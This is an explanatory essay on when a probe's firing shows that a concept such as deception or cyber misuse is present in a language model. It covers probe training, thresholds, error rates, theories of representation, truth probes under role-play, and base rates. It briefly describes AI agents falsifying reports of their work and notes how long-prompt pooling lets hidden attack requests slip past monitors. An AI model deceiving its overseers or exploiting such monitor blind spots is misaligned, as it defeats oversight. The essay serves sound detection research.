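# When a probe's detection of a concept shows that the concept is present in a model

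## Probes, features and the inference from a firing

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal activity of a neural network to predict whether some concept is present. In work on large language models, the concept often relates to safety, such as deception or a user's intent to misuse the model. The model turns text into numbers and passes them through a stack of layers before it produces a reply. A probe takes its input from partway through that stack, where it may pick up information that the reply does not reveal. Researchers also use individual "features", which a second network called a sparse autoencoder extracts from the same numbers. Both kinds of detector produce a score and fire when it exceeds a threshold.

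Probes take little extra compute to run, because the model already computes the activations they use. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report that their findings informed the probes Google has deployed against cyber misuse of its Gemini models. Any such use depends on inferring that a concept is present because the probe fired. Doctors make a similar inference when they diagnose a disease from a positive test, and much of the theory of diagnostic testing also applies to probes.

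### From a text to a firing

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, and in a large model each list has several thousand numbers. This list, written h, is the activation at that layer and token position. The researcher chooses which layer to read. Kramár's group used one from the middle of the model. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, read layer 20 of one model to detect spam and layer 50 of a larger one to detect dishonesty. They caution that nobody knows the best layer for a concept in advance.

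A linear probe has one weight for each number in the activation h, collected in a list w, and one constant b. To score a token, the probe multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the products, and adds the constant, which gives w·h + b. A higher score means the activation more closely resembles those of the training examples that had the concept.

A probe scores each token in a text, and the researcher must pool these scores into one. Suppose a four-token text gives the scores 0.7, 0.1, 3.2 and 0.0. Their mean is 1.0 and their maximum is 3.2. With a threshold of 2, a detector fires if it pools by the maximum but not if it pools by the mean, although the activations and the weights are the same. The researcher can also use only the last token's score, or average over a short sliding window, as *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) does to smooth its token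 scores.

The method of combining a probe's scores across tokens can decide whether a detector works. Kramár and colleagues tested linear probes on very long prompts, some of which contained a short request for a cyber attack hidden among whole repositories of code. When the scores were averaged over all tokens, the probe missed 99.13% of the attacks and fired on 0.5% of the harmless long prompts. A second version used the highest value of a running average weighted towards the latest tokens. It missed only 1.73% of the attacks but fired on 13.55% of the harmless prompts. A plain mean dilutes the scores of a few suspicious tokens among hundreds of thousands of harmless ones, while taking the maximum preserves those scores along with any stray high score in a long harmless text.

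The threshold is chosen last. A common method is to limit how often the detector may fire on cases without the concept, for instance to 1%, and to take the lowest threshold that stays within that limit on a set of validation cases. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026), which proposes a protocol for evaluating such alarms, then keeps that threshold fixed on separate test cases, since the detector will run that way in practice. Kramár and colleagues instead minimised a weighted sum of errors, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a harmless security question that resembles an attack 2. A threshold therefore reflects somebody's view of how serious each mistake is, and a firing from a cautious detector is different evidence from a firing from one that fires readily.

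Even limiting a detector's false alarms takes a fair amount of data. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) gives a minimum of 59 independent negative cases for 95% confidence that no more than 5% of new negative cases will set off the alarm. The threshold is set at the highest score among n negative cases. It is too low only if all n scores fall below the level that 5% of such cases exceed, which has a probability of 0.95 to the power n. This probability first drops below 0.05 at n = 59. The calculation does not show how often the detector fires when the concept is present.

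Small errors in setting a probe's threshold can substantially change its detection rate. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) rebuilt a deception probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had published in 2025 with a detection rate of at least 96% at a 1% false-alarm rate. The published method compared each reply's average token score with the threshold, but the released code set the threshold from individual token scores pooled across all the calibration replies. When Cooney and colleagues set it from per-reply averages instead, the detection rate on a set of role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%.

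### Where the weights come from

To train a probe, researchers collect examples with and without the concept, run them through the model, and store the activations with their labels. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used simple statements that were indisputably true or false, of the form "The city of X is in Y". They took the activation above each statement's final punctuation mark, because earlier experiments had shown that swapping the activations there changed the model's output on whether the statement was true.

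There are two standard ways to get w from such data. Logistic regression converts the score into a probability and adjusts w and b to bring the probabilities of the labelled examples as close as possible to their labels. The other method subtracts the mean activation of the negative examples from that of the positive examples, which requires no optimisation. The result, w = μ⁺ − μ⁻, points from the centre of the negative examples to the centre of the positive ones.

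Logistic regression and the difference of means can give different directions w for the same concept. Marks and Tegmark describe a case in which a model encodes truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another, and the two directions are not at right angles. The unrelated feature then affects any score taken along the truth direction. Logistic regression tilts w away from the truth direction to cancel this effect, which helps to separate the training examples. The difference of means removes the unrelated feature by subtraction, provided it is equally common in both groups. In their experiments the two methods classified about equally well, but the difference of means found directions with a stronger causal effect on the model's output. A probe can therefore be accurate even if w is not the direction the model relies on.

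For a concept like deception, the examples have to be more contrived. Cooney and colleagues trained their version of the deception probe on the same factual statements placed after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to deceive. They cut the last five words from each statement and trained on the activations of the last five remaining tokens. At run time, the score is the mean over the model's visible reply, and the threshold is set so that 1% of replies to ordinary instructions exceed it. Both methods of fitting w get information about the concept only from the labels, so w may also track any other difference between the two sets of examples.

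A sparse autoencoder feature is learned differently from a probe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes the method. An encoder turns the activation h into a much longer list z, and a decoder tries to rebuild h from z. Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the size of the entries in z, so that only a few entries are nonzero for any given token. Each entry is one feature. In one common design, the encoder computes a weighted sum of h plus a constant for each feature, and sets the feature to zero unless the sum exceeds a threshold learned for that feature. For each token, this is the same arithmetic as a linear probe. In another design, only the k largest sums are kept, so whether a feature fires also depends on the other features' sums.

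Features are learned without labels. Afterwards, a person or another language model looks at the texts on which a feature is most active and proposes a name based on what they have in common. With a probe, researchers choose the concept first and then fit the weights to it.

Naming a feature from its top examples has known hazards. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite an experiment in which annotators gave dramatically different meanings to the same directions in the language model BERT, depending on which collection of texts supplied the examples. They add that the method often yields plausible explanations even for arbitrary directions. The top examples also omit texts that activate the feature weakly and texts that contain the concept but don't activate the feature at all. A feature's label is a hypothesis about when the feature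 fires, and testing it requires labelled cases, as testing a probe does.

The two approaches can also be combined. Tyagi and Heimersheim picked the 1,024 features whose average activity differed most between positive and negative examples and trained a linear probe on those alone.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

To test a detector, researchers run it on cases where they already know whether the concept is present, and count four outcomes. The counts below are invented and cover 1,000 test cases, 100 of which have the concept.

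| | Concept present | Concept absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector fires | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Detector stays silent | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of cases with the concept in which the detector fires, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of cases without the concept in which it does not fire, here 855 of 900, or 95%. The false-positive rate is one minus the specificity, or 5%. Each of these rates uses a single column of the table. The share of the 125 firings that were correct uses the top row instead, so it also depends on the proportion of test cases that have the concept.

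Plain accuracy, the share of all cases that the detector gets right, is 93.5% here, but a detector that never fired would score 90%. Cooney and colleagues therefore report balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, which is 87.5% for the detector in the table and 50% for one that never fires. However, a firing can be weaker evidence from one detector than from another with the same balanced accuracy. A detector with 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity would also have a balanced accuracy of 87.5%, but it would fire on 180 of the 900 cases without the concept, four times as many as the detector in the table.

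These figures all depend on the chosen threshold, but the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it. The table has 100 cases with the concept and 900 without it, which make 90,000 such pairs. In 80 × 855 = 68,400 of them, the probe fired only on the case with the concept, so that case scored higher. In 20 × 45 = 900, it fired only on the case without the concept, so that case scored higher. The counts do not determine the order in the remaining 20,700 pairs, so the AUROC could be anywhere from 0.76 to 0.99.

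A probe with a high AUROC can also miss many cases at the threshold one needs. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents that use tools, reports a linear probe for falsification with an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set so that 2% of neutral turns raised an alarm, the probe caught 56.8% of the trajectories (complete records of an agent's run) that contained falsification. At 1%, it caught 18.9%. The AUROC averages over every threshold, including many that would produce too many false alarms for an operator to handle, whereas a monitor has to use a threshold that produces few.

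The 56.8% is a rate per trajectory and the 2% is a rate per turn, and a long trajectory has many chances for a false alarm. The two rates cannot go into one table like the one above until both are measured per trajectory or both per turn.

### The argument from a firing to presence

With these terms in hand, the inference takes the following form.

1. The detector fired on this case.
2. The detector fires much more often when the concept is present than when it is absent.
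3. The concept is not too rare, where the detector is in use, for that difference to settle the matter.
4. The rates measured on test cases hold for this case.

Therefore the concept is probably present.

Anyone with access to the model can check the first premise by running the text again. The second premise depends on the ratio of the probe's sensitivity to its false-positive rate, so both columns of the table are needed to support it. A probe that fires on everything has perfect sensitivity, but its firing is no evidence that the concept is present. The third premise depends on the base rate, which is the share of cases in which the concept occurs.

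The fourth premise often gets the least attention, although researchers can partly test it. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* uses the false-alarm rate on the test cases to check whether a threshold chosen on the validation cases carries over. Kramár and colleagues went further and built every test set to differ from the training and validation data, though a test set can include only the differences that somebody thought of.

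Some uses of a detector don't require the conclusion that the concept is present in the model. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope for lie detectors from a strong one. Under the weak hope, a detector is one auditing tool among several, and it is useful even if it responds to misbehaviour in general rather than to lying specifically. Under the strong hope, it can support claims such as that there is at least a 95% probability that a model does not have a certain goal. A company that passes uncertain cases to a slower and more expensive classifier, as in one of the designs by Kramár and colleagues, can use a probe whose firing proves little by itself, but a claim in a safety report that a model was lying requires all four premises.

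The argument leaves open what it means for a concept to be "present" in a model. Whether a cyber-misuse probe is correct depends on what the user asked for, which is a property of the prompt, whereas whether a lie detector is correct depends on whether the model believes the opposite of what it states, which is a property of the model. *AgentDecept* fed records of agents that ran on Gemini through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained the probe on the second model's activations. Whatever the probe detects is therefore present in GLM-4.7-Flash, which did not itself falsify anything.

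The second is the labels. Premise 2 depends on test cases that somebody has already sorted by whether the concept is present. Sharkey and colleagues point out that this is possible only for concepts that people can define precisely enough to build good data. Cyber security experts sorted the attack prompts, but there is no comparable authority on lies. Cooney and colleagues kept only questions that the model answers correctly when nothing pushes it to lie, and took the correct answers as evidence that it knew the truth. They warn that some of their labels may still be wrong, in which case even a perfect lie detector would not get a perfect score.

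## What it means for a concept to be present in a model

A deception probe that fires while a language model is writing fiction may be right or wrong, depending on what "present" means. Suppose a user asks for a scene in which Marta, a thief who has hidden a stolen necklace inside a piano, talks to the police. The model writes Marta's reply, "I have never seen that necklace", and the probe fires on that line. "Deception is present" could then mean any of four things.

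On the topic reading, saying that deception is present means only that the text is about deception. On the decodability reading, it means that someone could tell from the activations that the line is a lie. The use reading adds that the model uses this information to generate text, for instance when it has Marta avoid looking at the piano. On the attitude reading, the model itself is deceiving someone, meaning that it believes that what it tells the user is false and intends the user to believe it.

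| Reading | What "deception is present" claims | Marta's line | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | The text is about deception | True | Reading the text |
| Decodability | The activations carry information about whether the line is a lie | Almost certainly true | A probe that predicts this on new cases |
| Use | The model relies on that information as it writes | Plausible | Altering the activations and comparing the outputs |
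| Attitude | The model means to mislead its user | False | Evidence of what the model believes and aims at |

The user asked for Marta's lie and knows that it is one, so nobody is being misled. The same firing is therefore a true positive on the topic reading and a false positive on the attitude reading. Conversely, if a coding agent knowingly reports that it ran tests it never ran, deception is present on the attitude reading but not on the topic reading, because the text is about software.

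The choice of reading determines the labels and therefore the error rates. Suppose a probe fires on 50 replies. In 40, a fictional character lies, and in 10, the model misleads its user. If the labels record whether the reply contains a lie, all 50 firings are correct. If they record whether the model deceived its user, only 10 are. Sensitivity or specificity measured with the labels for one reading does not support a conclusion under another. An auditor who reports that a model lied needs the attitude reading.

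### Why decodability is a weak claim

Information theory gives decodability an exact meaning. Let Z be the property of interest, here whether a line is a lie, and let H(Z) be the uncertainty about Z, measured in bits. Let H(Z|h) be the uncertainty that remains once the activation h is known. The mutual information between them is the difference:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h)

If half the lines in a collection are lies, the uncertainty about whether a line is a lie, H(Z), is one bit. A probe that classifies 90% of the lies and 90% of the honest lines correctly leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the activations carry at least 0.53 bits about lying. The philosopher Cameron Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, counts a state as carrying information about a feature whenever the mutual information between them is above zero. Even a probe that is right only 51% of the time would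 show that this condition is met, if the result held up on enough cases.

Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, give an argument about contextual embeddings, meaning activations that depend on the whole sentence, that makes the claim look weaker still. The model computes its activations h(S) from the sentence S, and no computation can add information about a linguistic property Z that its input lacked. This is the data-processing inequality, I(Z; h(S)) ≤ I(Z; S). If no two sentences produce the same activations, one could in principle recover the sentence from the activations. That recovery is also a computation, so the inequality holds in the other direction as well, and the embeddings contain exactly as much information about Z as the sentence does.

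In Marta's scene, this means that the activations carry as much information about her lie as the prompt and the reply do. The text file in which the user saved the prompt and reply also carries as much. The activations of a network with random weights would too, as long as they differed for different sentences. This holds for the activations taken together, but one token's activation at one layer may have lost part of the sentence. It also assumes a decoder of unlimited power.

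A linear probe is limited, so its success also shows that a weighted sum can extract the information. Yetman defends simple probes on this ground. If a child can follow the clues in a scavenger hunt, you probably can too, but a clever friend's success doesn't prove that you can. Likewise, if a small linear probe can extract the information, the later layers of a large network should be able to as well. Yetman calls such information "exploitable", which does not imply that the network actually uses it.

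Yetman also suggests that if every probe fails, researchers have strong but defeasible evidence that the information is absent. This is hard to reconcile with the argument of Pimentel and colleagues. If the text determines whether Marta is lying, that information is still in the activations unless that layer has discarded it. The failures show only that these probes could not extract it.

### Harding's criteria and the dispute over misrepresentation

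If decodability is not enough for a model to represent something, what else does it take? The philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023), in *Operationalizing representation in natural language processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property Z while a system performs a task:

- Information: the pattern bears information about Z.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform the task.
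- Misrepresentation: the pattern could, at least in principle, misrepresent Z for some input.

For Marta's line, the property is that the line is a lie, and the task is to continue the story. A successful probe is evidence only that the information criterion is met.

The misrepresentation criterion affects how one interprets an apparent false alarm. Suppose the user changes the scene so that an accomplice hid the necklace and Marta never saw it, which makes her denial honest. If the model does not register the change, its activations may still mark the line as a lie, and the probe will fire. A reader who checks the probe's output against the story will count an error, but the error is in the model's representation of the story, which the probe detected correctly. In a different case, the model represents the story correctly and the probe responds to something else. The two cases look the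 same in a table of hits and false alarms, and only someone who allows that the model can misrepresent the story can tell them apart.

Yetman accepts versions of Harding's information and use criteria but rejects the requirement that misrepresentation be possible. On Yetman's reading, Harding includes this requirement because correct representation should explain why a system succeeds and misrepresentation why it fails. Yetman replies that success and failure also depend on how the system uses the representation. A driver who holds an accurate map of Toronto upside down will reliably get lost, while a driver whose map shows only the highways correctly will do well by staying on them. Yetman concludes that the possibility of error should not be a criterion for detecting representations, and adds that knowledge is a representational state even though nobody can know something false.

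The objection works against the motive it addresses, but there is another reason to want the criterion. Smoke carries information about fire but cannot be mistaken about it, and a theory of representation should distinguish merely carrying information from representing. Yetman does this with stricter conditions on use. The system's use of the information must enable robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state must play a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. A street map carries information about the ink its printer had in stock, but it does not represent the ink, because the driver does nothing with that information. Yetman's own examples include an inaccurate map, so both sides agree that representations can be wrong. They disagree about whether a researcher must show that a state can be wrong before calling it a representation, which makes little difference to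 the practice of probing.

A second disagreement matters more in practice. Harding's criteria are relative to a task, so a pattern might represent lying when the model answers questions but not when it writes fiction. Yetman objects that this gives up too much explanatory power, because a representation should be useful across tasks, as a map of Toronto is for any journey in the city. It is reasonable to hope for representations like that, but an experiment always tests use on some particular task. Showing that a model uses a direction to answer true-or-false questions does not show that it uses the same direction to write dialogue.

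### Concepts, propositions and attitudes

An auditor who finds that a model uses a concept may still not know what the model is representing with it. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) distinguishes concepts, such as "kill" or "humans", from propositions, which combine concepts into something that can be true or false. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". In Marta's scene, features for lying and for necklaces could both fire whether the story says she is lying about the necklace or says she is not.

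Researchers can also build probes for propositions, at least in small artificial worlds. Chalmers describes a 2021 experiment in which Belinda Li and colleagues gave a network sentences such as "The key is in the chest" and trained probes to decode whether the chest contained the key. Each probe covers one proposition, which researchers have to choose in advance. Feng and colleagues (2024) partly overcame this limit. They trained one probe to find names, another to find countries, and a third to determine which name belonged with which country, then combined the results into propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy".

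A system can also hold different attitudes towards a proposition. It might believe that a war has started, have a war as its goal, or suppose that one has started to work out what would follow. Writing fiction looks most like supposition, because the model works out what Marta would say, given that she hid the necklace, and does not need to treat the theft as real. A probe that finds "Marta hid the necklace" in the activations does not show which attitude the model has towards it.

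Anthropic researchers found a sparse autoencoder feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active when the model was being sycophantic. Chalmers points out that a system can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, much as a person can be a flatterer without ever thinking about flattery. The feature might therefore correspond to a trait of the model rather than to anything the model represents. Similarly, the name "deception" is not enough to establish whether a feature tracks stories about liars, the model's own conduct, or both.

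To deceive someone, a speaker must at least believe that a statement is false and want the listener to accept it. Chalmers thinks probing suits belief-like states but does not obviously extend to goals, because training a probe requires labelled cases and researchers have no independent record of a model's goals. So even a perfect probe for belief would establish only the belief part of the claim that a model is deceiving its user.

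Chalmers defines generalised attitudes, which do not require a mind, to answer the objection that language models have no minds and so no beliefs or intentions. In this generalised sense, even a thermostat represents the current temperature and has a goal temperature. The attitude reading can then be a claim about what plays the role of a belief or a goal in the model's processing, and researchers can test it without first settling whether the model has a mind.

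### Four standards for belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for judging whether a pattern of activations plays the role of a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree, and the better a pattern meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief.

Accuracy means that the decoded beliefs should mostly be true on questions where one would expect the model to have learned the answer. Beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs so well, and false ones would not. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this with interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where one starts by assuming that the speaker is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. But accuracy can only be tested on settled questions, where many other properties, such as being accepted by scientists,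 coincide with truth.

Coherence means that a model's beliefs should fit together. A model that strongly believes that Paris is in France should strongly disbelieve that Paris is not in France, and rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should not change the belief. The same decoding method should also work for combined sentences, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Researchers can test coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model should give "even" and "odd" probabilities that add up to one. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein found that truth probes with over 80% accuracy on a set of common facts fell to between 40% and 60% once the set included negated sentences.

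*Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) tested coherence in more detail. The researchers placed a premise before a statement and measured how much it changed the probe's estimate that the statement was true. "December is during the winter for New York", for example, should raise the estimate for "In New York, days are shortest in December". The probes did respond to relevant premises, so the researchers next replaced the premise with an unrelated sentence or random characters, neither of which should affect the estimate. For probes trained without premises, the irrelevant text often moved the estimate about as far as the real premise had. Training with premises reduced the effect of irrelevant text to roughly 40% to 70% of the real premise's effect in the smallest Llama 2 model. Schouten and colleagues conclude that attributing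 beliefs to models based on current truth probes misrepresents what goes on inside the models. They studied models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, and the sensitivity to irrelevant text could be a fault of the probes or of the models.

Uniformity means that the same decoding method should work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic standard, since a model could in principle track truth by a separate method in each domain. But people mainly want to measure a model's beliefs on questions they cannot already answer, and they can use an existing probe on those questions only if the model represents truth in the same way there. The evidence so far is mixed. Marks and Tegmark found cases where the truth direction differed even between affirmative and negative statements about the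 same cities.

The last standard, use, requires the model to rely on the representation as one relies on a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a model advising someone who is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Suppose a researcher alters the activations so that the model represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that the representation worked as a belief.

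Use is harder to test for beliefs than for grammar. If a model has just read "People", it should predict "are", and if a researcher switches its representation of the word from plural to singular, it should predict "is". Beliefs don't allow such a simple prediction, because what a system does with a belief also depends on its goals. A speaker can use the same accurate belief to inform or to mislead. Accurate beliefs also help a novelist, who has to remember where the necklace is to write a convincing denial. So if a model used the truth about the necklace, that would establish the use reading for Marta's scene, but the attitude reading would still be false.

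Accuracy alone is also far from enough for a lie detector to meet Herrmann and Levinstein's standards. Cooney and colleagues looked for their models' hidden beliefs in the models' written reasoning and concluded that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

### How removing or adding a direction tests use

To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers change it and watch what happens to the output. Many of these experiments assume that the model encodes the concept along one direction in the space of activations. Let u be that direction, scaled to length one. The dot product h·u then says how far the activation h extends along it. To remove the direction, the researcher subtracts that part:

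h′ = h − (h·u)u

The new activation has h′·u = 0, so a probe that scores along u gives every text the same score. To add the direction instead, the researcher computes h′ = h + αu, which raises the score by a chosen amount α. In either case, the rest of the model runs as usual from the altered activation, and the researcher compares the new output with the original output.

Removing the direction tests whether the output depended on it, while adding the direction tests whether it can change the output, which it might do even if the model normally produces that output in another way. In both cases, the change should also fit the concept. In Yetman's example, a pattern that carries information about parts of speech would not be representing them if disrupting it only made the model worse at telling dogs from horses.

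The clearest success comes from Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained on records of moves in the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes to read from its activations whether each square was empty, held one of the current player's pieces, or held one of the opponent's. When they added a vector to the activations to switch a piece from one player to the other, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. This is much stronger evidence than the probe's accuracy alone, because the output changed in the specific way we would expect if the activations represented the board.

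A positive result can mislead because one pattern of activations may encode several things at once. The intervention may therefore change the output through something other than the intended concept. To control for this, Harding proposes that probes for other properties should give about the same predictions after the intervention as before. A negative result is ambiguous because the model may have more than one way to produce the same output. Yetman compares this with a house that burns down when a grease fire and a lightning strike occur together. Preventing only one would not have saved the house, yet both were causes. Researchers can test for this by running the same input repeatedly and removing each suspected cause separately and then together, but only if they know what the other causes might be.

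### Truth probes when a model plays a character

Role-play tests these distinctions because a model speaking as a historical figure will affirm things it would otherwise deny. In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) had models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families take on the persona of a European scholar living in 1500. The models called 3% to 6% of the period's false beliefs true without the persona and 41% to 89% with it, and the truth probes' readings also shifted towards "true".

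Ghosh removed the truth directions to test whether the persona changed the models' answers by changing what they believed, as the probe results alone might suggest. This reduced the persona's effect on the answers by only 0% to 13%. Suppose a persona raises the share of falsehoods affirmed from 5% to 65%, an effect of 60 percentage points. A 13% reduction would still leave an effect of about 52 points.

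Ghosh also trained a truth probe at the position where the model generates its answer. The probe's readings correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but its direction accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. This is a clear case of information that is decodable but mostly unused. Ghosh infers that the persona acts through some other feature at the answer position. Ghosh is fairly confident of the effect but less confident of the mechanism, and tested only linear probes. The result could also be a case of Yetman's house fire, in which the truth directions contribute to the answer but another route would be enough without them.

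Sturgeon, Africa and Black reported in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (June 2026) that role-play barely moves a model's truth representations. They used 15 historical personas and compared false statements that the character would have accepted with false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected. They put the probe scores on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. After they fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in a character's voice, the model identified itself as the character 98.4% of the time, but the scores for falsehoods that the character would have accepted rose by only 0.05.

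The two studies disagree less than this suggests. Sturgeon and colleagues also found that, for all 15 personas, prompting and fine-tuning lowered the scores of falsehoods the character would have rejected more than the scores of falsehoods the character would have accepted. So the probe's scores follow the persona in relative terms, even though the accepted falsehoods stayed below the midpoint of the scale. In both studies, the model affirms a falsehood for reasons that have little to do with where its activations lie along the truth direction.

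Sturgeon and colleagues also checked the probes against behaviour. They presented one of the character's false claims as the model's own statement and then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The fine-tuned model defended the claim 14.2% of the time. They ran the same test on models with "emergent misalignment", in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly much more widely. In the Llama version, falsehoods such as denials of historical atrocities rose by 0.28 on the truth scale. The model defended false claims 56% of the time and reasoned from them in 82% of follow-up questions. Because the probe readings, the defence under challenge and the later reasoning all changed together, it is much more plausible to say that this model believes the falsehoods than that the role-players do.

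A third method, in which the model was trained more deeply on a written description of the character, weakens that pattern. The resulting model defended the character's beliefs 62.3% of the time, slightly more often than the misaligned model defended its claims, but its probe scores rose by less than half as much (0.124). Ranking models by behaviour can therefore give a different order from ranking them by probe score.

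The role-players pose the same problem for a lie detector as Marta does. A detector that fires whenever a model asserts something its activations mark as false would fire on a model that plays Aristotle and says the Sun orbits the Earth. The mismatch between statement and representation may be real, but the model has not deceived a user who asked to speak with Aristotle.

### Whether the persona result conflicts with earlier work

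Ghosh's result seems to contradict the earlier study by Schouten and colleagues, who concluded that truth directions are causal mediators of inference. Besides testing coherence, they intervened on Llama 2 13B. They took a premise that the text had affirmed, moved its activations towards "false" along the truth direction in layers 8 to 14, and measured the change in a later statement's estimated probability. The probability fell by around ten percentage points at most when the premise implied the statement, and rose when the premise contradicted it.

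The probe produced these probabilities by scoring the later statement along the same truth direction. Schouten and colleagues did not measure in this experiment whether the model's own answer changed. They showed that the position of one sentence along the direction affects the position of the next, whereas Ghosh showed that removing such directions has little effect on what a model says in character. These findings are compatible, because a model could carry truth values from premise to conclusion along this direction and still produce its answer in character by some other means.

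Marks and Tegmark's result is harder to reconcile with Ghosh's, because they did measure the model's answers. When they moved a false statement's activation along the truth direction, the model became more likely to call the statement true. But Ghosh removed the direction instead of pushing activations along it, and a push can change an answer that the model would normally reach without using that direction. Marks and Tegmark also asked plain questions about truth, without a persona. A model may well rely on its representation of truth for those questions and on something else when asked what a scholar in 1500 would have said.

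A researcher could test this explanation directly by applying the same removal to the same model with and without the persona, and recording its answers and the probe's readings of later statements. If removal disrupted the plain answers but not the ones in character, whether the model uses its truth direction would depend on the task, as Harding's criteria allow. If it disrupted neither, the evidence that models use these directions to answer questions would come mainly from pushes, which show that a direction can change a model's answers but not that the model ordinarily uses it.

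## How much a firing raises the probability of presence

Once a researcher has defined "present" and labelled the test cases to match, they can calculate how much a firing raises the probability that the concept is present. The calculation needs the detector's sensitivity, its false-positive rate, and the concept's base rate where the detector is used.

### Bayes' theorem for a detector

Suppose a detector runs on N cases, and a share p of them have the concept. With a sensitivity of s and a false-positive rate of f, it fires on N × p × s cases that have the concept and on N × (1 − p) × f cases that don't. Dividing the first number by the second gives the odds that a firing is correct:

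posterior odds = (s / f) × (p / (1 − p))

This is Bayes' theorem in odds form. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. The prior odds, p / (1 − p), are the odds before the detector fired. A firing multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, s / f. Odds of O correspond to a probability of O / (1 + O).

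The invented detector in the earlier table had a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%, so its likelihood ratio is 16. The concept was present in 100 of the 1,000 cases, so the prior odds were 1 to 9. Multiplying them by 16 gives posterior odds of 16 to 9, or a probability of 64%. This matches the table, where 80 of the 125 firings were correct. If only 10 of the 1,000 cases had the concept, 14% of the detector's firings would be correct.

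### Evidence, belief and action

The statistician Richard Royall distinguished three questions about data: whether they are evidence for a claim, what to believe, and how to act. Error Statistics' *Breaking the (Royall) Law! (of likelihood) (C)* (2014), a blog post that criticizes Royall's approach, notes that many statisticians and philosophers have accepted the distinction. The standard a probe's firing must meet depends on which of these questions it is used to answer.

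A firing is some evidence that the concept is present if the sensitivity exceeds the false-positive rate, because the likelihood ratio is then above one and the posterior probability is higher than the base rate. Even a detector that fires on 51% of lies and 50% of honest replies meets this condition, though its firing barely raises the probability of a lie.

To justify believing that the concept is present with probability at least t, the posterior odds must reach t / (1 − t). Rearranging Bayes' theorem gives the likelihood ratio this requires:

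s / f ≥ [t / (1 − t)] × [(1 − p) / p]

Being 95% confident that the concept is present means having odds of 19 to 1. If half of all cases have the concept, a likelihood ratio of 19 is enough to reach those odds. If one case in 1,000 has it, the odds before the firing are 1 to 999, so the likelihood ratio must be at least 19 × 999, or 18,981.

Whether a firing justifies an action also depends on how bad each kind of error would be. Let a be the loss from acting on a false alarm and m the loss from ignoring a real case. If P is the posterior probability, acting has the lower expected loss when (1 − P) × a is less than P × m, that is, when P exceeds a / (a + m). If ignoring a real case is 50 times as bad as reading a harmless transcript, someone should read the transcript whenever P is above 1/51, or about 2%. Suspending a customer's account requires a P above 80% if a wrongful suspension is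 four times as bad as a missed offender.

### One detector at several base rates

A detector with a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%, which would be a good result for a deception probe, has a likelihood ratio of 95. If it runs on 100,000 replies and the model lies in one out of ten, it fires on 9,500 of the 10,000 lies and on 900 of the 90,000 honest replies. So 9,500 of its 10,400 firings, or 91%, are correct.

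Now suppose the model lies in one reply out of 1,000. In 100,000 replies, the detector fires on 95 of the 100 lies and on 999 of the 99,900 honest replies, so only 95 of its 1,094 firings are correct. A firing therefore raises the probability of a lie from 0.1% to about 9%, a factor of nearly 90. That could justify a closer look, but it doesn't justify believing that the model lied, since the reply is still much more likely to be honest.

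The table gives the posterior probability for this detector at four base rates. It then shows what a detector with the same sensitivity would need for a firing to justify 95% confidence.

| Base rate | Posterior with a 1% false-positive rate | Likelihood ratio needed for 95% | False-positive rate needed | Negative test cases needed, with no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 171 | 1 in 180 | 540 |
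| 1 in 100 | 49% | 1,881 | 1 in 1,980 | 5,900 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 18,981 | 1 in 20,000 | 60,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 189,981 | 1 in 200,000 | 600,000 |

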